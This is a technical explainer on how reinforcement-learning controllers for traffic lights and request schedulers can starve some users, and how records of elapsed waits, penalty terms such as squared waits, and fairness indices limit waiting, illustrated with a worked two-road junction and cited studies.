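# Encoding waiting-time and fairness limits in reinforcement learning: penalties, Lagrange multipliers and overrides

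## How a reward for throughput can leave someone waiting indefinitely

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total of a numerical score. Engineers use it to control traffic lights, computing clusters and the servers that answer requests to language models, where many users share a scarce resource and the program decides who goes next. The obvious score is throughput, the number of users served per unit of time, or the average delay. Either can reach its best value while a few users wait for a very long time or forever. Designers can prevent this in several ways, which differ in how firmly they limit waiting, whom they protect and how much they worsen service for everyone else.

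### Agents, rewards and returns

The program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. For a traffic light, the environment is the junction and its cars. At each time step the agent observes the state, a description of the environment such as the queue on each road and the colour of each light. It then takes an action, such as keeping or changing the light. The environment moves to a new state and produces a reward, a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. If the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the arrangement is a Markov decision process.

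Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards from now on. In a task with no end that sum could be infinite, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Because arrivals are partly random, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible futures. For tasks that never end, some researchers drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step.

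If the reward counts departing cars, one that has waited ten minutes adds as much as one that has just arrived. *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026) rewards a controller for changes in throughput and evaluates it by throughput alone, on the grounds that delay falls as throughput rises until the road saturates. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) combines throughput with penalties for queues and waiting, and keeps the lights in a fixed order with a maximum green of 60 seconds, so every direction gets a turn. *DeCoR* (2026), a system that plans street layouts together with signal timings, uses a reward designed to stop a policy from improving average flow while causing extreme worst-case delays.

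### Three complaints about waiting

People who call a queue unfair may mean that someone waits endlessly, that someone waits longer than a set limit, or that one group waits longer than another.

*Transit-MP* (2025), a study of traffic lights that give priority to buses and trams, formally defines an endless wait, which it calls queue starvation. A movement, meaning one path through the junction, is starved if at some moment it has vehicles waiting and from then on never gets a green. A path that gets one green a day does not count as starved. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, report that some early researchers on computer networks similarly called an algorithm unfair only if it gave a user zero throughput. A finite experiment cannot confirm an endless wait, since the green might come after the recording stops.

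A waiting limit is the longest wait the designer allows any one user. It is easier to check than indefinite waiting, because a wait either exceeds the limit or does not. In practice, "starvation" can mean either waiting indefinitely or waiting far longer than the designer would accept.

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021) distinguish fairness to individual vehicles, which means few very long waits on any road, from fairness between traffic flows. For flows, they give each road a weight φ and want throughput divided by weight to be equal for both roads whenever both have traffic. Conflicting roads cannot have a green light at the same time, so exact equality is impossible, and they design their controller to keep the gap small.

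These complaints can easily occur separately. If cars on two roads all wait ten minutes, the roads are treated equally, but both may be over the limit. With a limit of two minutes, a road with ten-second waits and a road with hundred-second waits both comply, though the waits on one are ten times as long. A road can also receive its full share of throughput while a single car in its turning lane never moves.

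### Measuring the waits

The mean wait is the total waiting time divided by the number of users. The 95th percentile is the wait that 95% of users do not exceed, and the 99th percentile is the same for 99%. The maximum is the longest wait.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (Islam and Li, 2025) shows that a low average wait can coexist with very long individual waits. It simulates 18 junctions in Colorado Springs where self-driving cars, mixed in with human drivers, decide when to enter. With 40% of the cars self-driving, an earlier learned controller with no fairness term, included for comparison, had an average wait of 6.42 seconds but a 99th percentile of 151 seconds. On at least one approach, the average wait stayed above 60 seconds for 437 consecutive seconds of a 500-second measuring window, a duration Islam and Li call maximum starvation.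 Conventional traffic lights reached the full 500 seconds, the most the window could register, so learning agents are not the only controllers that neglect quiet roads.

If any of these figures is calculated only from completed waits, it leaves out users whom the system never serves. Including elapsed waits, the time that users still in the queue have waited so far, corrects this.

A different kind of measure scores equality directly. Jain's index, which Jain and colleagues proposed for shared computer systems, takes the amounts x₁ to xₙ that n users receive:

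J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / [n · (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)]

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when all users get the same amount and 1/n when one user gets everything. If k users share equally and the others get nothing, it equals k/n, so it can be read as the fraction of users the system favours. If one user gets nothing and the rest share equally, the index is 0.5 with two users but 0.99 with a hundred, so a high score does not rule out starvation.

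The inventors left open what x should measure. It might be throughput, response time or the fraction of each user's demand that the system meets. Raeis and Leon-Garcia use waiting times for x, so an index of 1 means only that everyone waits equally long, whether that is a second or an hour. They warn that a very high index may be undesirable, because forcing all waits to be equal can reduce throughput.

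### The two-road example

A small invented junction shows the problem. Time is divided into slots, and two cars arrive on the main road in each slot. They pass immediately if their light is green and take another route if it is red, so the main road never has a queue. One car is always waiting on the side road, because a new one arrives as soon as the last one leaves. Serving it takes three slots: a yellow to clear the junction, a green in which the car passes, and another yellow before the main road gets its green back. No main-road car can pass during those three slots. The reward in each slot is the number of cars that pass.

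If each side car waits W slots, then one side car passes every W slots, and the junction's cycle is W slots long.

- Serving the side road takes 3 slots of the cycle and leaves W − 3 slots of main-road green.
- In those slots 2(W − 3) = 2W − 6 main-road cars pass.
- One side car passes, which brings the total to 2W − 5.
- Dividing by the W slots of the cycle gives a throughput of 2 − 5/W cars per slot.

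The 5 is the net number of cars lost per service, because six main-road cars turn away and one side car gets through. W cannot be less than 3, the time a service takes. If the waits vary, the formula still holds with W as their mean.

Raising W always raises throughput, so no finite wait maximizes it. The upper limit is 2 cars per slot, and a policy reaches it only by never serving the side road. The table shows how the other measures change as W increases, counting only the cars that pass.

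| Wait of each side car (slots) | Throughput (cars per slot) | Mean wait | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 1.75 | 0.57 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.95 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Never served | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean wait, W/(2W − 5), falls as the side road's wait W grows, because side cars make up a smaller share of the cars that pass. As throughput rises, average delay therefore falls while the side car's delay rises. The 95th percentile drops to zero once W reaches 13, and the 99th once W reaches 53. In the last row every figure is perfect because the one waiting car is still at the light and so is not counted, though its elapsed wait grows without limit. Jain's index over the same waits is 1/(2W − 5), the lowest possible value for that number of cars. The index reflects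 the fact that one car does all the waiting, but it does not depend on how long that car waits.

In the table, serving the side road every 100 slots reduces throughput by only 0.05 cars per slot, or 2.5% of the maximum, compared with never serving it.

No value of the discount factor γ makes serving the side road worthwhile. Serving it once earns rewards of 0, 1 and 0 over the three slots, while leaving the main road on green earns 2 in each. The discounted loss is 2 + γ + 2γ², which is positive for every γ. Afterwards the junction is back in its original state, with green on the main road and one car waiting on the side road, so no later gain makes up for the loss.

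Subtracting a penalty c for each waiting car in each slot does not change the best policy in this example. The queue is one car in every slot under every policy, so the average reward becomes 2 − c − 5/W, and the best choice is still never to serve, however large c is. The agent also cannot determine from the queue length whether a car has waited 5 slots or 500. It may therefore need a record of past waiting.

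The same weakness exists in less extreme cases. Each slot that a car spends in a queue adds one to both the sum of queue lengths over time and the total waiting time of all cars, so the two sums are equal. One car that waits 100 slots adds as much to them as 100 cars that wait one slot each. Raeis and Leon-Garcia point out that a reward based on queue length can therefore minimise total waiting and still leave some cars with intolerable waits, because it ignores how long each has already waited.

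A similar problem in networking is known as the last packet problem. A scheduler that favours long queues can strand the last packet of a data flow, because no packets arrive behind it to lengthen its queue. *Delay-Based Back-Pressure Scheduling in Multihop Wireless Networks* (2010) ranks flows by delay instead, which removes the excessive waits without reducing throughput. At the junction, shortening the side road's waits does reduce throughput, because serving a side car means turning main-road cars away. The wireless result applies to loads that the network can carry, whereas the main road alone can fill every slot at the junction.

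### What capacity allows

In job scheduling, putting a one-minute job ahead of a ten-minute job delays the long job by one minute and lets the short one start ten minutes sooner. Repeating such swaps across a whole queue leads to the rule "shortest job first". *Clairvoyant* (2026) applies this rule to language-model requests. According to the paper, when job lengths are known, the rule gives the lowest mean wait of any rule that never idles with work waiting and never interrupts a running job. But it may also make a long job wait indefinitely if short ones keep arriving.

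*EWSJF* (2026), which describes another scheduler for language models, states that this must happen if short requests alone arrive as fast as the server can process them, because their queue never empties and the long requests never run. The problem is less severe below that point. In an experiment in *Beyond Prediction* (2026), eight processors ran at about 99% of capacity on a mix of 90% short and 10% long requests. Long requests that arrived later did not fare systematically worse than earlier ones under any of the schedulers. This rules out waits that keep growing, but individual waits could still be longer than a designer would accept.

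Capacity also limits how short a maximum wait any remedy can guarantee. No method can keep the side road's wait to 2 slots, because one service takes 3. A limit of 3 is possible, but then no main-road car ever passes and throughput falls to a third of a car per slot. With a second side road whose service also takes 3 slots, a limit of 5 slots for both is impossible, because the two services take 6.

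For real networks, *Transit-MP* defines an admissible demand region as the set of arrival rates for which some long-run division of green time serves every movement at least as fast as its vehicles arrive. Outside that region, some queue grows forever no matter how the lights are controlled. The study assumes demand strictly inside the region when it proves that a modified version of its controller never starves a movement.

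Even when a system has enough capacity on average, some expected delays may be infinite. Markakis, Modiano and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Max-Weight Scheduling in Queueing Networks with Heavy-Tailed Traffic*, studied data flows that occasionally arrive in enormous bursts. They proved that the expected delay of such a flow is infinite under any scheduling policy. They also proved that under Max-Weight, a standard rule that favours long queues, a flow without such bursts has infinite expected delay if it competes with a bursty one. The rule causes this second delay, and a different rule may avoid it.

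Where there is enough capacity, designers have four kinds of remedy. Penalty terms lower the reward when waits are long or unequal, with a weight that the designer fixes. Fair-welfare objectives replace the plain total with a formula that gives more credit for helping users who are worse off. Constraints keep the limit separate from the reward and enforce it with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that rise while the policy breaks the limit and fall while it stays within it. Overrides, such as timers, action masks and shields, take the decision away from the learned policy when a condition holds, for instance when a car's wait reaches the limit.

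## Giving the agent a record of past waiting

An agent that observes only queue lengths cannot time its services to a waiting limit. Suppose a side car at the two-road junction may wait up to 20 slots. The car passes in the second slot of its service, so the service must begin by the time the car has waited 18 slots. The most efficient policy within the limit keeps the main road on green when the car has waited 17 slots and changes the light at 18. The agent observes the same green light on the main road and the same single car on the side road both times.

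With no other information, the agent can serve the side road at every opportunity, never, or at random. Serving it at every opportunity cuts throughput to a third of a car per slot. If the agent instead starts a service with probability 1/18 at each opportunity, the mean wait is 20 slots and throughput is 1.75 cars per slot. A policy that serves the side road exactly every 20 slots has the same throughput, but under the random policy about 36% of side-road cars wait longer than the 20-slot limit. To reduce that share to 1%, the agent must start services so often that the mean wait drops to 6.4 slots and throughput to 1.22 cars per slot.

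A waiting limit is therefore non-Markovian when the state holds only queue lengths, because the best action also depends on the past. State augmentation fixes this by adding the missing history to the state. At the junction, adding the side car's elapsed wait is enough. This wait goes up by one in each slot and returns to zero when the car passes, so its next value depends only on the present state and what happens in that slot. One decision state becomes 18, one for each elapsed wait from 1 to 18 slots, and ordinary learning algorithms apply again.

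*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with benefits instead of waits. Two users have received 10 and 2 units, and the agent can give one more unit to either. The fairness score gives more weight to the smaller total, for example a weight of 2 for the smaller and 1 for the larger. Helping the poorer user then scores 2 × 3 + 10 = 16, and helping the richer one scores 2 × 2 + 11 = 15. If the first user had received 2 units and the second 10, the agent should help the first user instead, although the environment looks the same. Siddique and colleagues prove that adding the users' running totals to the state restores the Markov property.

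A record of past waiting does not change the agent's goal, so a penalty, constraint or override has to use it. Under a pure throughput reward, an agent with an exact record of waiting times still never serves the side road.

### What to record

The most complete record is a clock for each user, but its values have no upper limit. Stopping each clock at the waiting limit makes the number of states finite and still shows who is overdue. However, once several users have passed the limit, the agent cannot distinguish a wait of 25 slots from one of 500, so it cannot serve the longest-waiting user first. *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (2026) uses clocks that count down, so each job's state holds its remaining work and the time left before its deadline. These clocks don't need to be capped because a job leaves the system when its deadline expires,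 unlike a car waiting at a red light.

A smaller record keeps only the longest wait in each queue. If users leave in order of arrival, the one at the front has waited longest, so the agent can tell from that user's wait whether anyone is over the limit. *Delay-Based Back-Pressure Scheduling in Multihop Wireless Networks* uses the front packet's delay to avoid the last packet problem. In one simulation, a flow of ten packets competed with two flows that never stopped sending. The short flow's delay grew steadily over a million slots when the scheduler ranked flows by queue length, but stayed close to zero when it ranked them by delay.

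An agent that observes only the oldest wait on each road cannot plan for how soon the cars behind will need a green. For example, two side roads may each hold three cars, with the front car having waited 15 slots. If the other two cars on one road have waited 14 and 13 slots, that road will need two more greens very soon, whereas if they have just arrived, there is plenty of time.

The sum of waits is another single number per queue. Raeis and Leon-Garcia's delay-based controller observes it for each approach, along with the queue lengths and the colour of the light. The sum can hide one very long wait among many short ones, but it can still be useful outside reinforcement learning. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) adds cumulative waits to the way two widely used signal systems, SCOOT and SCATS, set their green times, and reports significantly fewer excessive waits. It also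 ends green phases early when few cars are using them, so the waiting record may not account for all of the improvement.

A running service deficit records how much service a queue is owed. Raeis and Leon-Garcia's throughput-based controller keeps a running total of the gap between the two roads' weighted throughputs. In the two-road example, this total works as a rough timer if the main road has a weight of 34 and the side road a weight of 1. Each slot of main-road green adds 2/34 to the side road's deficit, so the deficit reaches one car after 17 such slots, which is the schedule for a limit of 20. But the deficit tracks service to the road as a whole, not how long each driver has waited. If the side road gets three extra services early on, it builds up a credit that takes 51 slots of main-road green to use up. A car that arrives in the meantime can wait far beyond the limit while the record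 shows no deficit.

The table gives the number of states for one side road with room for three cars and a waiting limit of 20 slots. Every row includes the queue length, and waits run from 0 to "20 or more".

| Record | States | What the agent cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length only | 4 | Any wait |
| Clock for each car, no stop | Unlimited | – |
| Clock for each car, stopped at 20 | 2,024 | How far a car is over the limit |
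| Oldest wait, stopped at 20 | 64 | The waits of the cars behind |
| Sum of the stopped clocks | 124 | How the total divides among the cars |
| Service deficit in whole cars, from −20 to 20 | 164 | Any individual wait |

With four such roads, there are about 17 million combinations of oldest waits and about 17 trillion of individual clocks, too many for an agent to visit one by one. A neural network can take the waits as numerical inputs and generalise between similar values, but it loses the certainty of a table with a separate entry for every case.

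### When to check, and how much memory that takes

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, put the problem in general terms. A status function takes the history so far and gives one number for each person affected, such as the goods received or the elapsed wait. Another function combines these numbers into a fairness score. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four notions of fairness by the moments at which this assessment takes place:

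- Long-term fairness looks only at the end of the process.
- Periodic fairness looks at regular intervals and combines the results.
- Anytime fairness looks at every step.
- Bounded fairness looks whenever a chosen condition holds, for example after every dozen items handed out.

Their example is the delivery of 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for the next two. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Both are fair in the long term, but a monthly check shows that the first plan favours A for a time. Waiting limits need anytime fairness, judged by the worst moment. If the designer checks elapsed waits only at the end of the hour, an empty side road looks perfect even if its last car waited 50 minutes. Averaging over every step would dilute that wait.

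Alamdari and colleagues also prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when two conditions hold. The status function must have a finite number of possible values, and for each value, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, reading the history one step at a time, must be able to recognise the histories that lead to it. A waiting clock that stops at 20 meets both conditions, but one that counts without limit fails the first. Alamdari and colleagues point out that in practice a system may not run long enough for the distinction to matter.

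Adding memory gives the agent more states to learn about. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories), reduces the real experience needed. It builds on Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. From each real step, FairQCM generates others in which the environment behaves the same way but the agent's memory is different. For example, one slot of red for a side-street car that has waited 7 slots could also provide experience of a car that has waited 6, 8 or 17. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the version that stores its estimates in a table converges to the optimal values under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

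The method assumes that the memory has no effect on the environment, which is reasonable for a count of past deliveries. The assumption would fail at a junction where drivers turn round after a long wait, because a car that had waited 17 slots would then behave differently from one that had waited 7.

In the main experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted and earns zero reward. Otherwise, the reward is the sum over customers of log(doughnuts so far + 1), which rises more when the doughnut goes to a customer who has had fewer. Over ten runs of 1,000 training episodes, FairQCM reached higher fairness scores than agents that stored the full counts, stored only how many more doughnuts each customer had than the customer with the fewest, or reset the counts whenever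 all were equal. A recurrent network, which learns its own summary of the past, also did better than some of the hand-designed memories.

FairQCM had another advantage in that comparison because each of its training updates used 2,048 experiences, against 64 for the agents with hand-designed memories. It still did better in a smaller test without such batches, which had three customers, 12 steps and a table in place of a network. It also did better in a lending simulation with four applicants in two groups, where the agent had to even out the number of loans while earning a 10% profit margin, a target all the methods met. None of these experiments measured waiting times, and a customer can end up with as many doughnuts as the others despite a long gap without any.

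Given the recurrent network's results, learned memory is an option when nobody knows what to record. According to *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, such memories are often difficult to analyse. With a waiting limit, what to record is known in advance, so an explicit clock is usually the better choice, if only because an engineer can check it.

### Letting the past fade

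Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue that fair policies are hard to learn from a record of everything each user has ever received, because the record grows with time. They call such a record perfect recall. If a user can gain at most u_max per step, the total after step t can be as high as (t + 1)u_max. Dividing that range into bins of width Δ takes at least (t + 1)u_max/Δ bins per user, which gives at least ((t + 1)u_max/Δ)^n combinations for n users. Storing the average avoids the growing total, but updating it requires the number of steps so far, which also grows.

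Their remedy is to multiply the old record by a factor g below 1 before adding the latest gain u:

Zₜ = gZₜ₋₁ + uₜ = uₜ + guₜ₋₁ + g²uₜ₋₂ + …

The record cannot exceed u_max(1 + g + g² + …) = u_max/(1 − g), however long the system runs. With g = 0.9 and gains of at most 1, it stays below 10. The weight of a past gain halves every 6.6 steps at g = 0.9 and every 69 steps at g = 0.99.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with ten users and two indivisible resources per step. Two of the users always had high needs, so an agent maximizing only total benefit would serve them every time. Training lasted a million steps, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, with ten runs per setting. Perfect recall worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps, agents with perfect recall produced no less inequality than agents with no memory, while agents with discounted records could still learn fair policies.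 The best g depended on the fairness score. A value of 0.9 was enough when the score was the product of the users' totals, but 0.99 was needed when it was the smallest total.

These experiments are better evidence that learning is slow than that it is impossible. The theorem is about the number of cells in a grid, whereas the agent was a neural network that took the records as scaled numbers. Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge that perfect recall was catching up in some runs when training stopped and should succeed given enough time. The theorem also concerns records that store totals. One of Alamdari and colleagues' agents stored only each user's lead over the lowest total, which keeps the numbers small as long as the policy keeps users roughly level.

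With discounting, the record of a queue that goes without service eventually stops showing how long the queue has waited. Suppose g = 0.9 and a queue normally gets one unit of service every ten steps, so that its record is 1.54 just after each service. If service stops, the record falls to 0.008 after 50 steps and is practically zero after 500. The queue still ranks as the worst off, but if the fairness score is the smallest record, serving it raises the score by the same amount after 500 steps as after 50, so the incentive to serve it stops growing. One service after 500 steps lifts the record to 1, about two thirds of its normal level, although the queue has missed some 50 services. A record with perfect recall would still show almost the whole shortfall.

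That loss matters to a designer who wants to compensate for past neglect, because compensation needs a long memory. Kumar and Yeoh point out that a long memory can also overcompensate. If Alice uses a system alone for ten steps and Bob then joins, a system with perfect recall may give Bob many later resources to make up for the time before he arrived. A waiting limit requires no compensation after service, but it does require an accurate measure of each user's current wait. An elapsed-wait clock provides this measure, starting only when the user arrives and returning to zero on service. If the policy keeps to the limit, the clock never exceeds it, so it needs no discounting.

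### Estimating waits from counts

Many junctions have sensors that count queued cars but cannot follow each one. Raeis and Leon-Garcia showed how to calculate the sum of waits from the counts. During a red light, the sum D grows in each step by the current queue length q. Since the previous increase equalled the previous queue length, they can write the update in terms of the last two sums and the change in the queue, Δq:

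Dₜ = 2Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ₋₂ + Δqₜ

If the queue is 2, 3, 3 and then 5 cars long, the running sums are 2, 5, 8 and 13. Adding up each car's wait gives the same total. Two cars have waited four steps each, one has waited three, and two have waited one each, which makes 8 + 3 + 2 = 13.

The procedure sets every sum to zero whenever the light changes, so a car that fails to get through on green starts the next red with no recorded wait. In heavy traffic, a driver might wait through three one-minute reds, but the sum would never include more than one minute of that driver's wait. Raeis and Leon-Garcia's junction has only two phases, so the reset never happens partway through a road's red. At a junction with separate turning phases, a turning lane still waiting for a green would lose its record every time the other lights changed. It would be safer to subtract only the waits of cars that have left.

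Simulators can introduce a similar error. *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, a vehicle's standard waiting time resets to zero as soon as its speed exceeds 0.1 metres per second. A car that creeps forward one place in the queue then appears to have just begun waiting. A waiting limit should count time from when the car joins the queue.

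A controller cannot record the waiting time of road users its sensors miss. Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reinforcement Learning with Partial Vehicle Detection for Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, trained a controller that could detect only cars with a radio transmitter. Its reward covered all cars, since the simulator had complete information during training. At moderate traffic levels, detecting 20% of cars achieved about 80% of the possible reduction in waiting, but undetected cars still waited longer than detected ones. The gap was wide in sparse traffic and small in dense traffic, where the detected cars represent the rest of their queue.

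Probability explains much of this. With a detection rate of 20%, a queue of ten cars goes entirely undetected about 11% of the time, but a lone car goes undetected 80% of the time. A driver alone on a quiet side road, whom a waiting limit should protect, is therefore the most likely to be missing from the data. Including that driver in the reward does not help the agent recognise when the driver is waiting. Zhang and colleagues also force the light to change after a maximum phase time, which works without detecting anyone.

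### Which action caused the wait?

Even with accurate clocks, the agent must solve the credit-assignment problem of working out which of its actions made a wait long. If a side car in the two-road example waits 100 slots, the agent has chosen 97 times to keep the main road green, and each choice added one slot. Raeis and Leon-Garcia note that the full wait is unknown until the car passes, and that even then it is unclear how much of the wait each action caused.

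Penalizing the whole wait only when the car leaves would make matters worse, because the penalty would come just after the agent had finally served the car, and a car that never left would bring no penalty. Raeis and Leon-Garcia instead base the reward at each step on the waits so far. Including those waits in the state also helps, because the agent can learn separate values for a car that has waited 10 slots and one that has waited 90. The expected penalty for exceeding the limit then propagates back, state by state, to the earlier decisions that lead to it.

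*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) describes a scheduler that makes a sensible choice just before a burst of large jobs. The burst, rather than the choice, causes the long queues and large penalties that follow. Many training methods judge an action by comparing its return with a baseline, typically the average return from the same state. This comparison can be unreliable when jobs arrive at random, because the arrivals can affect the return much more than the action does.

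*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) uses a baseline that also takes the arrival sequence into account, so an action taken before a busy spell is compared only with other actions taken before the same spell. In a test with two servers, where the best policy is to send each job to the shorter queue, only the agent trained with this baseline came close to that policy. During training, the technique requires the arrival sequence, which a simulator can supply.

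## Penalties for waiting and inequality in the reward

A penalty gives the agent a reason to use its record of waiting. The designer chooses a term P that measures waiting or inequality and subtracts it from the main reward. With throughput as the main reward, each slot earns

r = (cars that pass) − c · P

The penalty weight c is a fixed number that sets how much P counts against throughput. The learning algorithm stays the same. The agent still maximises a single total, so it will keep a car at a red light whenever the extra throughput outweighs the penalty. How long the car can wait depends first on the form of P and then on c.

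### Five common penalty terms

The table applies five terms to the two-road example. The third column gives the side-car wait that maximizes average reward per slot for an agent that observes the elapsed wait d.

| Penalty term | P in each slot | Best wait for the side car | What the term leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total queue | Number of waiting cars | No finite wait | How long anyone has waited |
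| Squared waits | Sum of 2d − 1 over the waiting cars | √(5/c) slots | Which road a car is on |
| Queue variance | Mean squared distance of the queue lengths from their average | No finite wait | How long anyone has waited, and whether all the queues are long |
| Throughput deviation | Size of the running gap between the roads' weighted throughputs | 20 slots for any c above 0 | Individual cars |
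| Longest current wait | Largest d at the junction | √(10/c) slots | Everyone except the car that has waited longest |

The variance here is 0.25 under every policy, so, like the total queue, it cannot change which policy is best.

The squared-wait term grows while the side car waits. If each side car waits W slots, the penalty for one car, with weight c, adds up to cW², or cW per slot, and the average reward is 2 − 5/W − cW. This is highest at W = √(5/c), which is 20 slots for c = 0.0125. If the penalty instead uses the longest current wait, which averages (W + 1)/2, then c = 0.025 gives the same 20 slots.

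The throughput deviation uses the same weights as the service-deficit record, 34 for the main road and 1 for the side road. Thirty-four main-road cars pass for each side-road car exactly when the mean wait, W, is 20. At any other mean wait, the gap and the penalty grow without limit, so in the long run even a tiny c is enough to hold W at 20, and the designer has in effect set the wait by choosing the road weights.

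Penalizing the longest current wait seems closest to the purpose of a waiting limit, but it gives the agent little guidance when several cars are overdue. If cars on two side roads have waited 50 and 49 slots, serving the first lowers the penalty by only 1. A car that has broken down at the light sets the maximum from then on, so neglecting the other cars adds nothing to the penalty. Riehl and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2020) measured fairness by the longest delay of any vehicle, in a controller they trained with Fairness Scheduling Proximal Policy Optimization.

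### How a charge per slot becomes a squared wait

Raeis and Leon-Garcia charge only for the waits so far, but their charges for each car add up to a penalty that grows with the square of its full wait. In each time step, the agent pays for the amount by which each waiting car's squared wait has just grown. When the elapsed wait rises from d − 1 to d, its square rises by d² − (d − 1)² = 2d − 1. They add 1 for the step itself and use a weight a for the squared part:

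charge at elapsed wait d = 1 + a(2d − 1)

A car that waits w steps pays this charge for d = 1, 2, …, w. The ones add up to w, and the odd numbers 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2w − 1) add up to w². The total is therefore

w + a·w²

With a = 2, a car that waits four steps incurs penalties of 3, 7, 11 and 15, which total 36, or 4 + 2 × 16. A single wait of 100 steps incurs a total penalty of 20,100, while 100 waits of one step each incur 300. A total-queue penalty would be the same in both cases. The same two sums, of waits and of squared waits, appear in Jain's index, and Raeis and Leon-Garcia use this to explain why increasing a should make waits more equal.

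The controller can calculate the charge from the queue length and the sum of waits, without a clock for each car. For a queue of q cars whose elapsed waits add up to D, the charges come to (1 − a)q + 2aD. But this total can lead the agent to serve many short waits before one long one. Suppose one road has a single car that has waited 100 steps, and another has ten cars that have each waited 10. With a = 2, another step of red adds charges of 403 for the lone car and 430 for the ten. If one green would clear either road, the agent does better to release the ten first.

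The total w + a·w² also applies only if the agent does not discount. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for never serving a car is finite, at most 100 + 19,900a counted from the first step of its wait. But that penalty rises by 200a with every step the car has already waited, so an agent that observes elapsed waits will eventually do better by serving the car.

*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which simulates seven junctions in Atlanta, uses nearly the same penalty in a different form. At each step, the controller is penalized for every car's delay so far, divided by the longest delay the designer expects. If the delay grows by one per step, a wait of w steps adds up to a penalty of w(w + 1)/2 before the division, which again rises with the square of the wait. Only delay at the current junction counts. Otherwise, main-road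 cars would bring delay from earlier junctions and get priority over cars on side streets. The drawback is that a driver who has stopped at six lights counts as a new arrival at the seventh.

The signal system of Riehl and colleagues, which does not learn, uses a steeper penalty of e^N − 1, where N is the largest total wait on any opposing road. Raising N from 10 to 20 raises the penalty from about 22,000 to 485 million, so the choice of unit for N greatly affects the penalty. By their formula, the penalty can stop the busiest road's green light from getting longer but cannot shorten it.

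### Early tests at a single junction

Raeis and Leon-Garcia tested the squared-wait reward at one four-way junction in the SUMO traffic simulator. Cars arrived at random on the major road and in bursts on the minor one. Each green lasted at least seven seconds, after which the agent chose every five seconds whether to change the light. The agent was a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. They trained agents with weights of 0 and 2, using five random seeds for the weight of 2. The agents with a weight of 2 had much lower 95th-percentile and maximum waits during training.

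They then compared the trained agent with two fixed-rule controllers. Max-pressure gives green to the movements with the largest difference between the queues entering and leaving the junction. Self-organising lights change once enough cars are waiting at red, if the minimum green time has passed and the traffic approaching the green light permits it. The trained agent had the lowest maximum wait of the three on the major road, and did about as well as max-pressure on the minor road. Self-organising lights let more major-road cars through without stopping, but produced a longer tail of extreme waits, especially on the minor road.

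This is good early evidence that penalizing squared waits shortens the tail of waiting times, but it comes from one junction with two phases. A simple untrained rule also matched the agent on the road where starvation was most likely.

In the second experiment, the throughput-deviation penalty instead protected the busy road from the quiet one, because it applies when a road gets too much service as well as too little. The reward was minus the total queue, minus 0.01 times the size of the running gap. Traffic on the minor road rose to 0.25 cars per second for 500 seconds out of every 2,000 and otherwise stayed at 0.1. These surges disturbed the major road's throughput under both rule-based controllers. Under the learned controller, it stayed steady, and average waits were shorter on both roads.

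*Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) increases the reward for serving a car instead of penalizing its wait. A car that passes after a travel time T adds T^η to the reward, where η is a fixed exponent called the equity factor. When η = 0, every car adds 1, so the reward measures only throughput.

With this reward, the agent can earn more by holding a car back. Releasing a lone car at travel time τ earns τ^η, and releasing it a second later is worth γ(τ + 1)^η at present. The earlier release is better only if η is smaller than ln γ / ln(τ/(τ + 1)). With γ = 0.99, this limit is about 0.105 for a car that has been travelling for 10 seconds and 1.01 after 100 seconds. η also has a lower bound, because if it is too small, the agent earns more by keeping a saturated road on green permanently than by ever releasing a car from a side road.

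At the two-road junction, giving the reward on release is a weak remedy for long waits. Suppose each main-road car yields a reward of 1 and the side car yields W^η after waiting W slots. The average reward is then 2 − 6/W + W^(η−1). With η = 0.5, the wait that maximises this average is 144 slots, and no exponent brings it below about 69. When η ≥ 1, the average keeps rising with W, so the agent gains by postponing the service indefinitely.

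Yan and colleagues' agent still performed well in simulation. They trained it once, with η = 0.25, and tested it on 150 one-hour traffic patterns against rule-based controllers tuned separately for each pattern. In the heaviest traffic, 86.3% of cars got through within the hour, compared with 81.8% under max-pressure. They measure equity by the spread of travel times among cars that got through, which leaves out about one car in seven in the heaviest traffic.

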